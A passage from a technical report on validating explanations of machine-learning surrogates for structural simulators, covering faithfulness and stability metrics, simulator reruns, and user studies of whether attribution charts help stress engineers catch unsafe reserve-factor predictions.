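Each explanation is exactly faithful to its own surrogate. For either surrogate, SHAP, integrated gradients and removing one load at a time would all return the same contributions, so a better explanation method would not help. But both explanations are wrong about the simulator, which matters as soon as the loads stop varying together. At (1, 0), B gives a reserve factor of 1.2 to a part that the simulator predicts will fail. At (0.2, 1.6), A gives a reserve factor of 3.0 to a part that the simulator also predicts will fail.

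Faithfulness therefore differs from physical correctness, which is how well an explanation matches the simulator or the real part. Faithfulness is still worth checking, because an unfaithful explanation can hide a surrogate's errors. Suppose a faulty method returned contributions of 1 and 0.5 for surrogate B. Those numbers are right for the simulator but not for B, so an engineer who knew the physics would approve both the explanation and B.

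### Removing inputs

The simplest faithfulness tests take the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, set them to a baseline value, and record how the prediction changes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, collect the formulas for several of these tests. For a set R of highly ranked inputs, two of them are:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with R removed)

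sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R kept)

High comprehensiveness shows that the surrogate's prediction depends on those inputs. Low sufficiency shows that those inputs are enough by themselves to produce the prediction, so a lower sufficiency score is better, despite the name.

The two scores can conflict. Suppose a surrogate predicts stress as the larger of loads a and b, plus half of load c. With all three loads at 1, it predicts a stress of 1.5. One explanation ranks a first and another ranks c first.

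| Input ranked first | Stress without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Stress with it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| c | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Removing a changes nothing because b takes its place, so c scores higher on comprehensiveness, while a scores higher on sufficiency. Neither score is wrong. Shanklin and colleagues argue that such measures test different claims about the model, and that the choice between them should depend on what people will use the explanation to assert.

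Both scores also assume that a higher output supports the result being explained, which makes sense for a classifier's confidence. But removing a load usually raises a reserve factor, so a correct explanation of the panel network would get a negative comprehensiveness score. Engineers can avoid this by scoring the predicted stress instead, or by using the absolute change in the output.

Faithfulness correlation uses the attributions themselves as well as their order. The analyst draws many random sets S, all with the same number of inputs, and calculates

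faithfulness correlation = Corr(sum of the attributions in S, f(x) − f(x with S removed))

A value near 1 means that inputs with larger attributions have larger effects when removed. The attributions could still be the wrong size, because doubling all of them leaves the correlation unchanged. Adding 0.5 to every attribution also leaves it unchanged, since every set has the same number of inputs, but a load that lowers the stress by 0.2 could then appear to raise it by 0.3.

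### Infidelity

Infidelity, which *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced, tests whether an explanation predicts the effect of changing the inputs:

infidelity = average of (w·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here I is a random change to the inputs, and w contains each input's attribution per unit. A value of zero means the explanation predicted every tested change exactly. SHAP values are contributions measured from a baseline rather than effects per unit, so putting them straight into the formula compares different kinds of quantities.

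In the two-load example, the slopes (3, 0) have zero infidelity for surrogate A. If the analyst changes each load independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the simulator's true slopes, (2, 1), have an infidelity of 0.08 as an explanation of A, because they differ from A's slopes by 1 for each load and 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. The physically correct explanation scores worse, as it should, because infidelity measures how faithful an explanation is to the surrogate.

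If the analyst instead keeps the two loads equal, to stay close to the training data, any pair of slopes that adds up to 3 gets an infidelity of zero, even 10 for x1 and −7 for x2. An infidelity score therefore means little unless the analyst also reports how they changed the inputs.

### Stability and sparsity

Stability measures how much an explanation changes when the case changes slightly:

max-sensitivity = largest value of ‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ for small changes r

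Average sensitivity uses the mean instead of the largest value. Low values are reassuring, because two nearly identical panels should normally get nearly identical explanations. However, a program that returned the same chart for every panel would score zero, the best possible value. A correct explanation can also change abruptly where a panel switches from one buckling shape to another. Comparing the explanation's sensitivity with the surrogate's own is more informative. The 2019 paper proves that if the explanation changes much more than the model does, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby.

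Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, found that a more stable explanation method can be less faithful. They tested LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one input at a time with its average, on 32 classification datasets. Among models with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 90–95%, on cases that every model classified correctly, LIME was more stable than KernelSHAP, with an average sensitivity of 0.18 against 1.36. But it was less faithful, scoring 0.13 against KernelSHAP's 0.28 on a scale where 1 is best.

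The stability figures are rough. For the most accurate models, LIME had an average sensitivity of 0.374 and a max-sensitivity of 0.344. An average can't exceed the maximum of the same numbers, so the two scores must come from different random changes or settings.

Sparsity measures how few inputs carry the explanation. A common version, complexity, is the entropy of the attributions:

complexity = −Σ p_j ln p_j, where p_j = |φ_j| / Σ|φ|

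A low complexity value means that an engineer can concentrate on a few loads, but they may not be the right ones. In the example, A's explanation has a complexity of 0, compared with 0.64 for the simulator's and 0.69 for B's, but A gets this best score by leaving out a load that matters. Complexity also tends to rise with the number of inputs. Pereira and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between the two, so a surrogate with 26 inputs will usually look worse than one with six.

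### Benchmarks of the measures

Researchers usually can't tell which of two explanations is better, so they struggle to judge a measure of explanation quality by its rankings. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) avoided this problem by deliberately damaging explanations. They turned explanations of models for 13 datasets into curves, one for each input, and either added noise to the curves or shuffled each curve's values. They then counted how often each measure gave the intact explanation a better score than the damaged one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

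| Measure | Correct after moderate noise | Correct after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilding the predictions | 93% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 35% |
| Sparseness (Gini index) | 37% | 29% |
| Complexity | 34% | 28% |

They proposed "rebuilding the predictions" themselves. It adds up the effects that an explanation assigns to each input and measures how closely the sum reproduces the model's predictions on unseen cases. They acknowledge that the test may favour this measure somewhat, because the test damages curves and the measure uses them. It still did no better than faithfulness correlation.

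The two sparsity measures were worse than guessing because noise tends to inflate a few attributions, which makes the explanation look more concentrated. A benchmark that treats sparsity as a sign of quality can therefore give an explanation a higher score after noise has degraded it.

Infidelity's failure after shuffling is more surprising. Selbæk and Hammer's explanation is that the measure depends on the size of the attributions, which shuffling doesn't change. A mismatch in units may also contribute, since this test's attributions are contributions and infidelity needs effects per unit.

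*DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that process documents, also found infidelity to be an outlier. The rankings of explanation methods by infidelity and by a monotonicity measure did not correlate with those by the other faithfulness measures. Another measure had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with the rest. But when Selbæk and Hammer compared four intact explanations of the same model, infidelity agreed with their rebuilding test about as well as faithfulness correlation did (0.43 against 0.45). Infidelity may be adequate for choosing between reasonable explanations but miss some badly wrong ones. Stability and sparsity had almost no correlation with the rebuilding test.

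An explanation method can also score highly because the measure uses nearly the same procedure as the method. Pereira and colleagues found that feature ablation often scored between 0.98 and 1 on one faithfulness measure, apparently because both replace inputs and record the change in output. An applicant who reported only that score would provide very little evidence that the explanation is faithful to the surrogate.

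*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. For a surrogate, faithfulness correlation and the rebuilding test are a reasonable pair because the rebuilding test detects errors of scale that correlation misses. None of these benchmarks included a surrogate for a physics simulator, so their percentages may not apply to one.

### Disagreement between explanations

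Analysts can also compare explanations with one another. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) defines four scores based on the k most important inputs. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

If two explanations of a panel share four of their top five loads, their feature agreement is 0.8. Rank agreement counts a shared input only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if its attribution has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if both match. All of these scores depend on k, the number of top inputs compared. If k were 26, the panel's feature agreement would always be 1 because both lists would contain every input. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) adds a score that measures the share of pairs, among inputs the user selects, that both explanations put in the same order. A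 stress engineer could use it to compare explanations on only the loads that matter for buckling.

Two methods may disagree about the same surrogate because they measure different things, for example by using different baselines. If one method gives different explanations for two equally accurate surrogates, the training data may not determine which loads matter, as with A and B.

Saves and colleagues compare surrogates with a score borrowed from search engines. For each surrogate, they calculate

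DCG = Σ (size of the j-th ranked attribution) / log₂(j + 1)

They divide one surrogate's DCG by the other's, average over the cases, and then average the results in both directions. A value near 1 is meant to show that the rankings agree. But suppose a third surrogate, C, learned 3·x2, which also fits the training data. If the analyst ranks each surrogate's inputs by its own attributions, A and C both have a DCG of 1.5 at (0.5, 0.5), so the score is 1 even though they depend on entirely different loads. Listing both sets of attributions in the same order lowers the score to 0.63, which still looks high for explanations with nothing in common.

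Disagreement can also come from the explanation method. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models on house prices and 85 on wine quality, and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. When the SHAP explanations of two models have different top inputs, each model should respond more strongly to its own top input than the other model does. About 70% of such pairs failed this test.

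They also found that between 26% and 33% of the inputs with almost no attribution still affected the predictions or the explanations. In 33% to 70% of cases, the ratio between the two largest attributions did not match the ratio between the corresponding inputs' effects. All the models they kept were tree ensembles, whose stepped outputs may respond unevenly to small changes, so a smooth network might do better. Still, an engineer should be wary of a statement such as "shear contributes twice as much as compression" until someone has tested it.

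Agreement between explanations is no more reliable as evidence. In the wine data, LIME ranked the same input first for all 27 models in almost every case. The way engineers train surrogates can also produce agreement. Many fitting procedures tend to produce small coefficients, and of all the linear formulas that fit the two-load data, B has the smallest sum of squares (4.5, against 9 for A). A team that trained ten linear surrogates this way would get B every time. The explanations would agree perfectly, and all ten surrogates would pass the failing part at (1, 0).

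### Rerunning the simulator

Saves and colleagues write that the ideal check would calculate SHAP values on the simulator itself, but that this is intractable because each case needs thousands of runs. Comparing slopes is much cheaper. A slope is the change in the output per unit of one input, with the other inputs fixed:

slope_i ≈ [f(x_i + h) − f(x_i − h)] / 2h

The check is worthwhile even when the surrogate predicts very accurately. In *Sensitivity-Constrained Fourier Neural Operators for Forward and Inverse Problems*, Behroozi, Shen and Kifer (2025) trained a neural network to predict swirling flow from a simulation with two adjustable parameters. Its predictions had an R² of 0.997, but its slopes with respect to both parameters had an R² of only 0.036, so it was almost useless for predicting how the flow would change if someone changed a parameter.

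They also found that including the simulator's slopes in training raised the R² for the slopes to about 0.99 and left the predictions nearly as accurate as before. In another test, with parameters up to 40% beyond the training range, the R² of the ordinary network's predictions fell to 0.53, while the network trained on slopes had an R² of 0.91.

For the panel network, engineers could proceed as follows:

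1. Train at least two more surrogates on the same runs, using different types of model, and keep those that meet the accuracy target.
2. Calculate attributions for the design cases with each surrogate, using the same method and baseline.
3. Select the cases with predicted reserve factors between about 0.95 and 1.10, the cases where the surrogates disagree about the main loads, and a few random cases.
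4. Set the tolerances for reserve factors and slopes in advance.
5. Rerun the simulator at each selected case, and again with each load slightly raised and slightly lowered.
6. Compare the reserve factors, the signs of the slopes and their sizes.
7. Make some larger changes that break the patterns in the training data, such as high shear with almost no compression.
8. If the surrogate fails, add the new runs to the training data, retrain it, and repeat the check on different cases.

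In the two-load example, A and B disagree at (0.5, 0.5), so engineers would select that case. Four simulator runs give slopes of 2 and 1. A's slopes are 3 and 0, and B's are 1.5 and 1.5. B has the right sign for both loads, so it would pass a check of signs alone. The run at (1, 0) then gives a stress of 2. Adding that result to the training data determines both coefficients for any linear surrogate. The coefficient of x1 must be 2, and since the two coefficients add up to 3, the other must be 1.

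The random cases in step 3 guard against mistakes that the surrogates share. The unshifted run in step 5 is needed to catch a constant error, which does not affect the slopes.

A SHAP value and a slope can have opposite signs, so engineers should not use the sign of one to check the other. A below-average shear load on a panel raises the predicted reserve factor above the average, so its SHAP value is positive, but the slope is negative because more shear would lower the reserve factor. To check the SHAP value itself, engineers have to move the load towards its baseline in the simulator. In the example, setting x1 to zero lowers the stress from 1.5 to 0.5, which confirms its true contribution of 1.

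The step size, h, can also be too small or too large. If the solver reproduces a reserve factor only to within 0.001, the difference between two runs can be wrong by 0.002. That error is 4% of a 0.05 change in the reserve factor, but 100% of a 0.002 change. A very large step may cross from one buckling shape to another. Comparing the slopes from two step sizes reveals either problem.

The tolerance for slope errors can be set from the design margin. Suppose a panel has a reserve factor of 1.03 and its shear load could turn out 0.2 units higher than planned. A slope error of 0.15 per unit would use up the margin of 0.03, so the tolerance has to be well below 0.15. *Diff-NekRS* (2026), which describes a flow solver that calculates its own slopes, uses a preset tolerance of 5% when comparing them with slopes from repeated runs. That is probably too strict for surrogates generally, but it indicates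 how closely two methods can agree on the same solver.

### The cost of the reruns

*Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) reports that these slopes require two solver runs per input. The panel's 26 inputs therefore need 52 runs per case, plus one for the case itself. If each run takes a minute, the 2,120 runs for 40 cases would take about 35 hours on one computer. Belyaev and colleagues used 200,000 runs to train their panel surrogate, so the check would need about 1% as many.

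Saves and colleagues' DRAGON aircraft simulation takes two to five minutes per run and has ten numerical inputs and two categorical ones. Estimating slopes for the numerical inputs would take 20 runs per case, or 40 to 100 minutes. Computing exact Shapley values for all 12 inputs would take 4,096 runs even with a single baseline design, or more than eight days at three minutes per run.

With a slower simulator that takes six hours per run, 53 runs would take 13 days for one panel. Checking only the five loads on which the surrogates disagree would need 11 runs and take less than three days. Some solvers offer an adjoint calculation, which finds the slopes for all the inputs at once. According to *Physics Enhanced Deep Surrogates for the Phonon Boltzmann Transport Equation* (2025), this requires only one more solution of a system similar to the original. Each output needs its own adjoint solution,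 so the panel's six reserve factors would take about seven solutions instead of 53. However, a solver that calculates slopes for skin thickness may not do so for the loads.

All these slopes describe the surrogate only near the selected cases. They won't show a jump just beyond the tested step or an effect that appears only when several loads change together, though the larger changes in step 7 may reveal either one.

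### Known physics

Some checks need no new simulator runs, so engineers can apply them to millions of the surrogate's predictions:

- Monotonic trends: with everything else fixed, more shear should not raise the reserve factor for shear failure.
- Symmetry: for a flat, symmetrical metal panel under pure shear, reversing the shear should leave the reserve factor unchanged.
- Units and scaling: changing from newtons to kilonewtons should not affect the result. In a linear analysis, doubling every load should halve every reserve factor.
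- Limits: as the loads approach zero, the reserve factor should grow without bound. For a thin flat panel, the buckling load grows with the cube of the thickness, so making it 10% thicker should raise the reserve factor for buckling by about 33%.

Each rule has to be true of the actual part. Tension can stabilise a panel against buckling, so a correct surrogate would break a rule that every load lowers the reserve factor. The symmetry rule may fail for a composite panel whose layers run at unequal angles, and the scaling rule fails if the panel also carries a constant stress from heating.

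A surrogate can also pass every physics check and still be wrong. In surrogate B, the stress rises with both loads, doubles when they double, and is zero when they are zero. Surrogate A fails only if engineers require the stress to rise with x2, rather than just not fall. These checks can quickly expose some faulty surrogates, but they do not replace comparing slopes.

Known trends also help find faults in explanation software. Selbæk and Hammer found that the standard LIME program stores two copies of its coefficients for regression models, one with the signs reversed. They had read the wrong copy, so every explanation had the wrong signs. They now test their code on a model whose output is known to rise with one input, and check that that input's coefficient is positive. *XAI-Units* (2025) applies the same idea more widely, in a benchmark of unit tests for explanation methods.

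### Errors in the simulator

Rerunning the simulator can't reveal the simulator's errors, because a good surrogate learns them too. Patel (2026), in *The Symbol of the Surrogate*, showed this with a wave that should travel at constant speed without changing height. He trained identical networks on two solvers with different faults, one that shrinks short waves and one that delays them. Over the shorter half of the wavelengths, the first solver kept an average of 39.5% of a wave's height after one step, and the network trained on it matched that figure to three decimal places. The other network kept the full height but delayed the waves by as much as its solver did.

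If an engineer had checked either network against its own solver, the slopes would have matched almost perfectly. The fault appears only in a comparison with something else, such as an exact solution, a different type of solver or a finer mesh. For the panel, engineers could repeat a few of the selected cases on a finer mesh. If the surrogate matches the original simulator but the finer mesh gives a different slope, the error comes from the simulator. Adding more runs of the same simulator to the training data would only reinforce that error. Patel found that further training on just 25 exact examples removed nearly all of the solver's signature, although the network's other errors remained.

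Physical measurements can reveal errors that different simulators share, but they rarely cover the altered cases needed to check an explanation. Chakraborty and Chen (2026), in *Do Better Scores Mean Better Physics?*, tested four surrogates on measured airflow around a wing section. They found that smoothing out the velocity fluctuations in the most energetic 10% of the input changed all four forecasts more than smoothing a random 10% did. They do not conclude that the surrogates had learned the right physics. Smoothing the energetic regions removes more energy, so a larger response is expected, and nobody had measured how real air behaves after such a change.

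They also found that models can rank differently depending on which quantity is measured. One surrogate had a lower velocity error than their reference network (0.102 against 0.121) but a higher error in the energy of the fluctuations (0.653 against 0.533). An engineer concerned with average lift might choose that surrogate, but the reference network would be better for a part that fluctuating loads could crack.

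## Testing explanations with engineers and certifiers

An explanation can match both the network and the simulator and still not help the engineer who reads it. She may misread it, ignore it, or find it so convincing that she stops checking. An applicant who claims that explanations help reviewers catch unsafe predictions therefore has to give reviewers the explanations and count how many unsafe predictions they catch.

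Few researchers test explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found only 128, or 0.7%, that had done so. The true share is probably higher, because they looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" in titles and abstracts. A smaller survey they cite found that about one in five of 300 conference papers had evaluated with users. Many of the 128 studies are also weak. Thirteen don't report how many people took part, several had only two or three experts, and many asked little more than whether the explanation was explainable.

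### Three grades of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

| Grade | Who takes part | Task | Example for the panel network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts | The real task, or a shorter version of it | Stress engineers decide which predicted reserve factors to accept |
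| Human-grounded | Lay people | A simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one | Students look at the loads and a chart and guess what the network will predict |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A formula stands in for human judgement | Faithfulness correlation |

The more relevant grades of test are also more expensive. A formula takes almost no effort to apply, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate for types of model that studies with people have already validated. Lay people are cheaper and easier to find than stress engineers, and they can choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output, or work out what change to the inputs would alter it. For tests with experts, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend checking whether the explanations help as much as ones people write for others doing the same task, which is a demanding standard. For the panel, the human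 explanation could be a short note from a second stress engineer.

A simplified task is useful only if its results carry over to the real one, and they may not. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested the same two kinds of explanation on two tasks. A simulated AI system estimated from photographs whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a given percentage, and was wrong a quarter of the time. It explained its answers with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it recognised.

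In the simplified task, 183 people predicted the system's answer about a meal's fat content. They were right 64% of the time whether the explanation showed similar meals or listed ingredients, but they trusted the system more when it showed similar meals. In the real task, another group judged the fat content themselves with the system's help. They trusted the system more when it listed ingredients, but when its answer was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time with the lists, compared with 63% with the similar meals. The simplified task did not reveal that difference, which would matter most for safety.

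The participants knew little about the subject. Without help, they answered a yes-or-no question correctly 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing, so they would struggle to check the system. A stress engineer has more knowledge to check a prediction against.

### What to measure

| Measure | For the panel network | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | How close engineers come when they estimate the network's reserve factor | Whether the network is right |
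| Finding planted faults | The share of planted unconservative errors that they reject | Sound predictions that they also reject |
| Decision accuracy | The share of all decisions that are right | Rare errors, since accepting everything scores 99% if 1% of predictions are unsafe |
| Appropriate reliance | How often they follow the network when it is right and when it is wrong | The cost of each kind of mistake |
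| Time | Minutes per case | Whether the extra minutes helped |
| Workload | Ratings of mental demand and effort | Whether the effort led to better decisions |
| Stated trust | Agreement with a sentence such as "I trust this network" | Whether the network deserves it |

To measure reliance, researchers often ask people to decide once before they see the model's answer and again afterwards. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks at the cases where the person's first decision differed from the model's, and defines three fractions:

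- switch rate = share of these cases in which the person changes to the model's answer
- over-reliance = share of the cases with a wrong model answer in which the person changes to it
- under-reliance = share of the cases with a right model answer in which the person does not change to it

Suppose an engineer first disagrees with the panel network on 100 cases, and the network is right in 80 of them. She switches to the network's answer in 60 of those 80 cases and in 12 of the 20 where it is wrong. Her switch rate is 72%, her under-reliance is 25% (20 of 80) and her over-reliance is 60% (12 of 20). You could not tell from the switch rate alone that she accepted most of the network's errors.

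A reviewer can also score well at finding faults without being able to tell unsafe predictions from safe ones. Someone who rejects 70% of all predictions at random will, on average, reject 70% of the unsafe ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore separates how often people follow a recommendation from how well they distinguish one situation from another. Any study of the panel network has to report how many predictions reviewers wrongly rejected as well as how many errors they found.

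### Stated trust is a poor substitute

Explanations reliably increase the trust people say they have in a system. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers gave significantly higher trust ratings with full explanations than with none. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports a study of 213 people using a task in Bayesian optimisation, a search method that usually relies on a surrogate to choose the next trial. Explanations given as pictures, rules or plain language all raised total trust scores by similar amounts, but ratings of how understandable and predictable the system was did not consistently rise.

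Neither result shows whether the extra trust was deserved. In the fat-content study, people rated their trust in the system at an average of 3.68 out of 5 when the explanations listed ingredients and 3.44 when they showed similar meals, but people were worse at noticing the system's errors with the ingredient lists. An applicant who used trust ratings to choose between the two types of explanation would have picked the less safe one.

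People's stated intentions are no better as evidence. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a dashboard with a chatbot for industrial decisions, measures "intended reliance", the stated willingness to rely on a system in later tasks. The paper distinguishes this from actual acceptance of recommendations. A certifier should make the same distinction when an applicant reports that nine out of ten engineers say they would use an explanation.

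Satisfaction still matters because engineers may not use a tool they dislike, so it belongs in a study as an extra measure.

### Readable models and missed errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the strongest evidence that transparency can backfire. In its four experiments, a total of 3,800 lay people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear formula. Only some participants could see the formula's coefficients. The formula used either two inputs or eight, but both versions gave the same rounded predictions for all the ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

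In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those shown the two-input formula were best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people shown an opaque model with eight inputs, even though following them would have improved their estimates.

One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the formula's coefficients corrected the price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with lower prices and 750 new participants, gave the same result.

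Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula took up so much attention that people overlooked the odd layout. Their other two experiments support this. When people estimated every price before they saw the model, those who later saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

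The experiments had many participants but tested very few errors. The effect was clear for the invented apartment and less consistent for a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and other errors might have given different results. Still, an applicant can't assume that a readable polynomial will help engineers notice when it is wrong. The experiments also suggest an easy remedy in putting the warning for unusual load combinations next to the prediction, where reviewers will see it before they study any coefficients.

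### Data scientists and SHAP plots

Professional training is not a reliable protection. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted people's incomes. Five used SHAP charts and six used an additive model, all with a short tutorial.

Participants identified an average of 2.5 of six issues. Most did well on the two that were general questions of judgement, such as whether a model trained on data from 1994 would still work today, but they usually missed the four faults that Kaur and colleagues had planted in the data. The 11 participants had 44 chances in total to find a fault and did so 11 times (25%). That rate is generous because they got credit for any sign of suspicion or confusion.

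To plant one fault, the researchers replaced the ages of some high earners with the average, 38, which produced a sharp peak in the chart at that age. One participant noticed the peak and could not explain it, but decided that it "makes sense". In another fault, two inputs carried the same information, so the credit was split between them, as can happen with shear and compression in the panel network. Only three of the 11 participants noticed. Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

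In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues showed about half of them charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. This group was less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but rated it just as ready for use. People read the additive model's curves more accurately than SHAP charts and found them less demanding.

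A study should include some wrong explanations that sound right, because faults in a surrogate are often subtle. A stress engineer would probably notice a chart in which skin thickness had no effect on buckling, but compression is a believable explanation for many failures that are actually caused by shear.

### When explanations reduce over-reliance

People may accept an AI's wrong answers because checking them is too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea with 731 people who looked for maze exits with help from a simulated AI. Explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers on hard mazes, where they saved more effort, but made little difference on easy ones. Simpler explanations and higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

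By this reasoning, a SHAP chart may do little to help engineers check the panel network's predictions. To check that shear contributed −0.12 to a reserve factor, an engineer would have to run the simulator, and she could then check the reserve factor directly. A list of the five most similar simulator runs, with their reserve factors, would be much easier to check. If all five reserve factors are between 0.93 and 0.98, a prediction of 1.10 looks suspicious.

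*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. A difference of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. Neither giving an explanation nor showing the system's confidence made a significant difference.

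The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment with fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. With photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%.

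Nobody can estimate six reserve factors from 26 inputs at a glance, so checking the panel network is more like the hotel-review task than the bird task. The comparison overstates the harm of unnecessary rejections, though, because in most of those experiments a person who rejected the AI's answer replaced it with their own. A reviewer who rejects a reserve factor sends the case to the simulator, so an unnecessary rejection uses computing time but doesn't introduce an error.

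*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the earlier review using AI agents to search for new studies and extract the results. In 420 papers, almost none of which the earlier review had covered, people with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (by 0.35). This time, people improved more when the AI gave an explanation.

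That finding offers little support for explaining surrogates. The review covers only generative AI and excludes simple predictive models. Vaccaro and colleagues also call the comparison exploratory, because the experiments with explanations may differ in other ways from those without. An explanation can also raise average scores just by persuading people to follow a system that is usually better than they are, which would make them worse at catching its rare errors.

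### Studies with engineers, pilots and controllers

Most experiments on AI-assisted decisions use lay people and simple tasks. Few studies involve experts in engineering or aviation, and those below did not test whether an explanation helps an expert notice when a surrogate makes an unsafe error. The interviews with certification experts mentioned earlier recorded their expectations but did not measure how well they performed with an explanation.

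*Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025) is the study closest to design work. Its participants designed gear trains with a model that suggested the next part. A participant who knew little about gears decided to trust the model and take its top suggestion, and so did an experienced designer. When the model gave every option the same probability, the experienced designer became frustrated and did not fall back on his own judgement. One designer is weak evidence, but his behaviour is a reason not to assume that expertise prevents over-reliance.

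In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) asked 32 professional pilots to choose an airport for an emergency diversion. The pilots used a system that recommended airports, one that gave continuous hints about limitations such as a wet runway, one that did both, or one with no AI. The hints let pilots think more about matters outside the system's scope, and pilots decided faster when hints were combined with recommendations. For panels, the equivalent would show the unusual loads and the nearest simulator runs first, then the predicted reserve factor.

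*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports air traffic controllers' comments on two AI agents. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its decision. In one case the controllers objected that a marked aircraft did not matter, because the one behind it was gaining on it at only 12 knots. Developers could act on a criticism this precise, and a stress engineer could criticise a list of critical loads in the same way. The controllers found the agent that planned for all aircraft at once harder to interpret than the simpler, rule-based one, even though the planning agent displayed complete plans.

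Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They do not report how many controllers took part or measure whether the display improved decisions. They also asked the controllers to think aloud, which can change behaviour. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people think aloud during the real fat-content task, their preferences resembled those from the simplified task, probably because talking made them pay more attention to the explanations. Thinking aloud is useful for improving a display before a study, but it is a poor way to estimate how many errors reviewers will catch in their normal work.

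### A study for the panel network

If an applicant wants to rely on reviewers who see an attribution chart beside each prediction, the test should measure whether the chart helps them catch unconservative errors that the other safeguards missed.

The choice of errors is the most important part of the study's design. A prediction of 1.03 with a lower bound of 0.99 is not a useful test case, because the system would send it to the simulator anyway. A suitable case has a prediction of 1.10, a lower bound of 1.04 and a simulator value of 0.96. The errors should be real ones from the network's test runs. If the researchers changed a correct 0.96 on the screen to 1.10, the contributions in the chart would no longer add up to the number shown, and a careful reviewer could spot the error by adding them up.

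The test cases should also include errors with different causes. An attribution chart might expose a prediction that depends on the wrong load, but not a network that overstates every reserve factor by the same amount. A study that planted only errors the chart can reveal would exaggerate the chart's value.

The study could then run as follows:

1. Write down the main measure, the smallest worthwhile improvement and the analysis before anyone takes part.
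2. Recruit stress engineers who did not help to build the network, and train them as the company would train its reviewers.
3. Show each engineer 40 predictions, eight of them unsafe, and say that some are wrong but not how many.
4. Show half the sound and half the unsafe predictions with the chart and half without it, in an order that differs between engineers.
5. Keep everything else on the screen the same, including the loads, the lower bound and any warnings.
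6. Ask the engineer to accept each prediction or send it to the simulator, and record the decision, the reason and the time.
7. Collect ratings of workload and trust at the end.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar plan to compare explanations based on Shapley values. Each participant also works without explanations. The study keeps the layout fixed and balances the cases across the decision thresholds.

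If enough engineers are available, it would be worth adding a third version of the screen that shows a chart belonging to another panel. If reviewers catch as many errors with the wrong chart as with the right one, any benefit comes from looking longer at the screen, not from the explanation's content.

### How many reviewers

Suppose reviewers catch 50% of the unsafe predictions without the chart, and the applicant wants to detect a rise to 70%. The usual standards are a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of finding one that does. For two separate groups and independent judgements, the number needed in each group is

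n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93

where 0.6 is the average of the two detection rates. Only judgements of unsafe predictions count towards the 93, because an engineer can't catch an error in a sound one.

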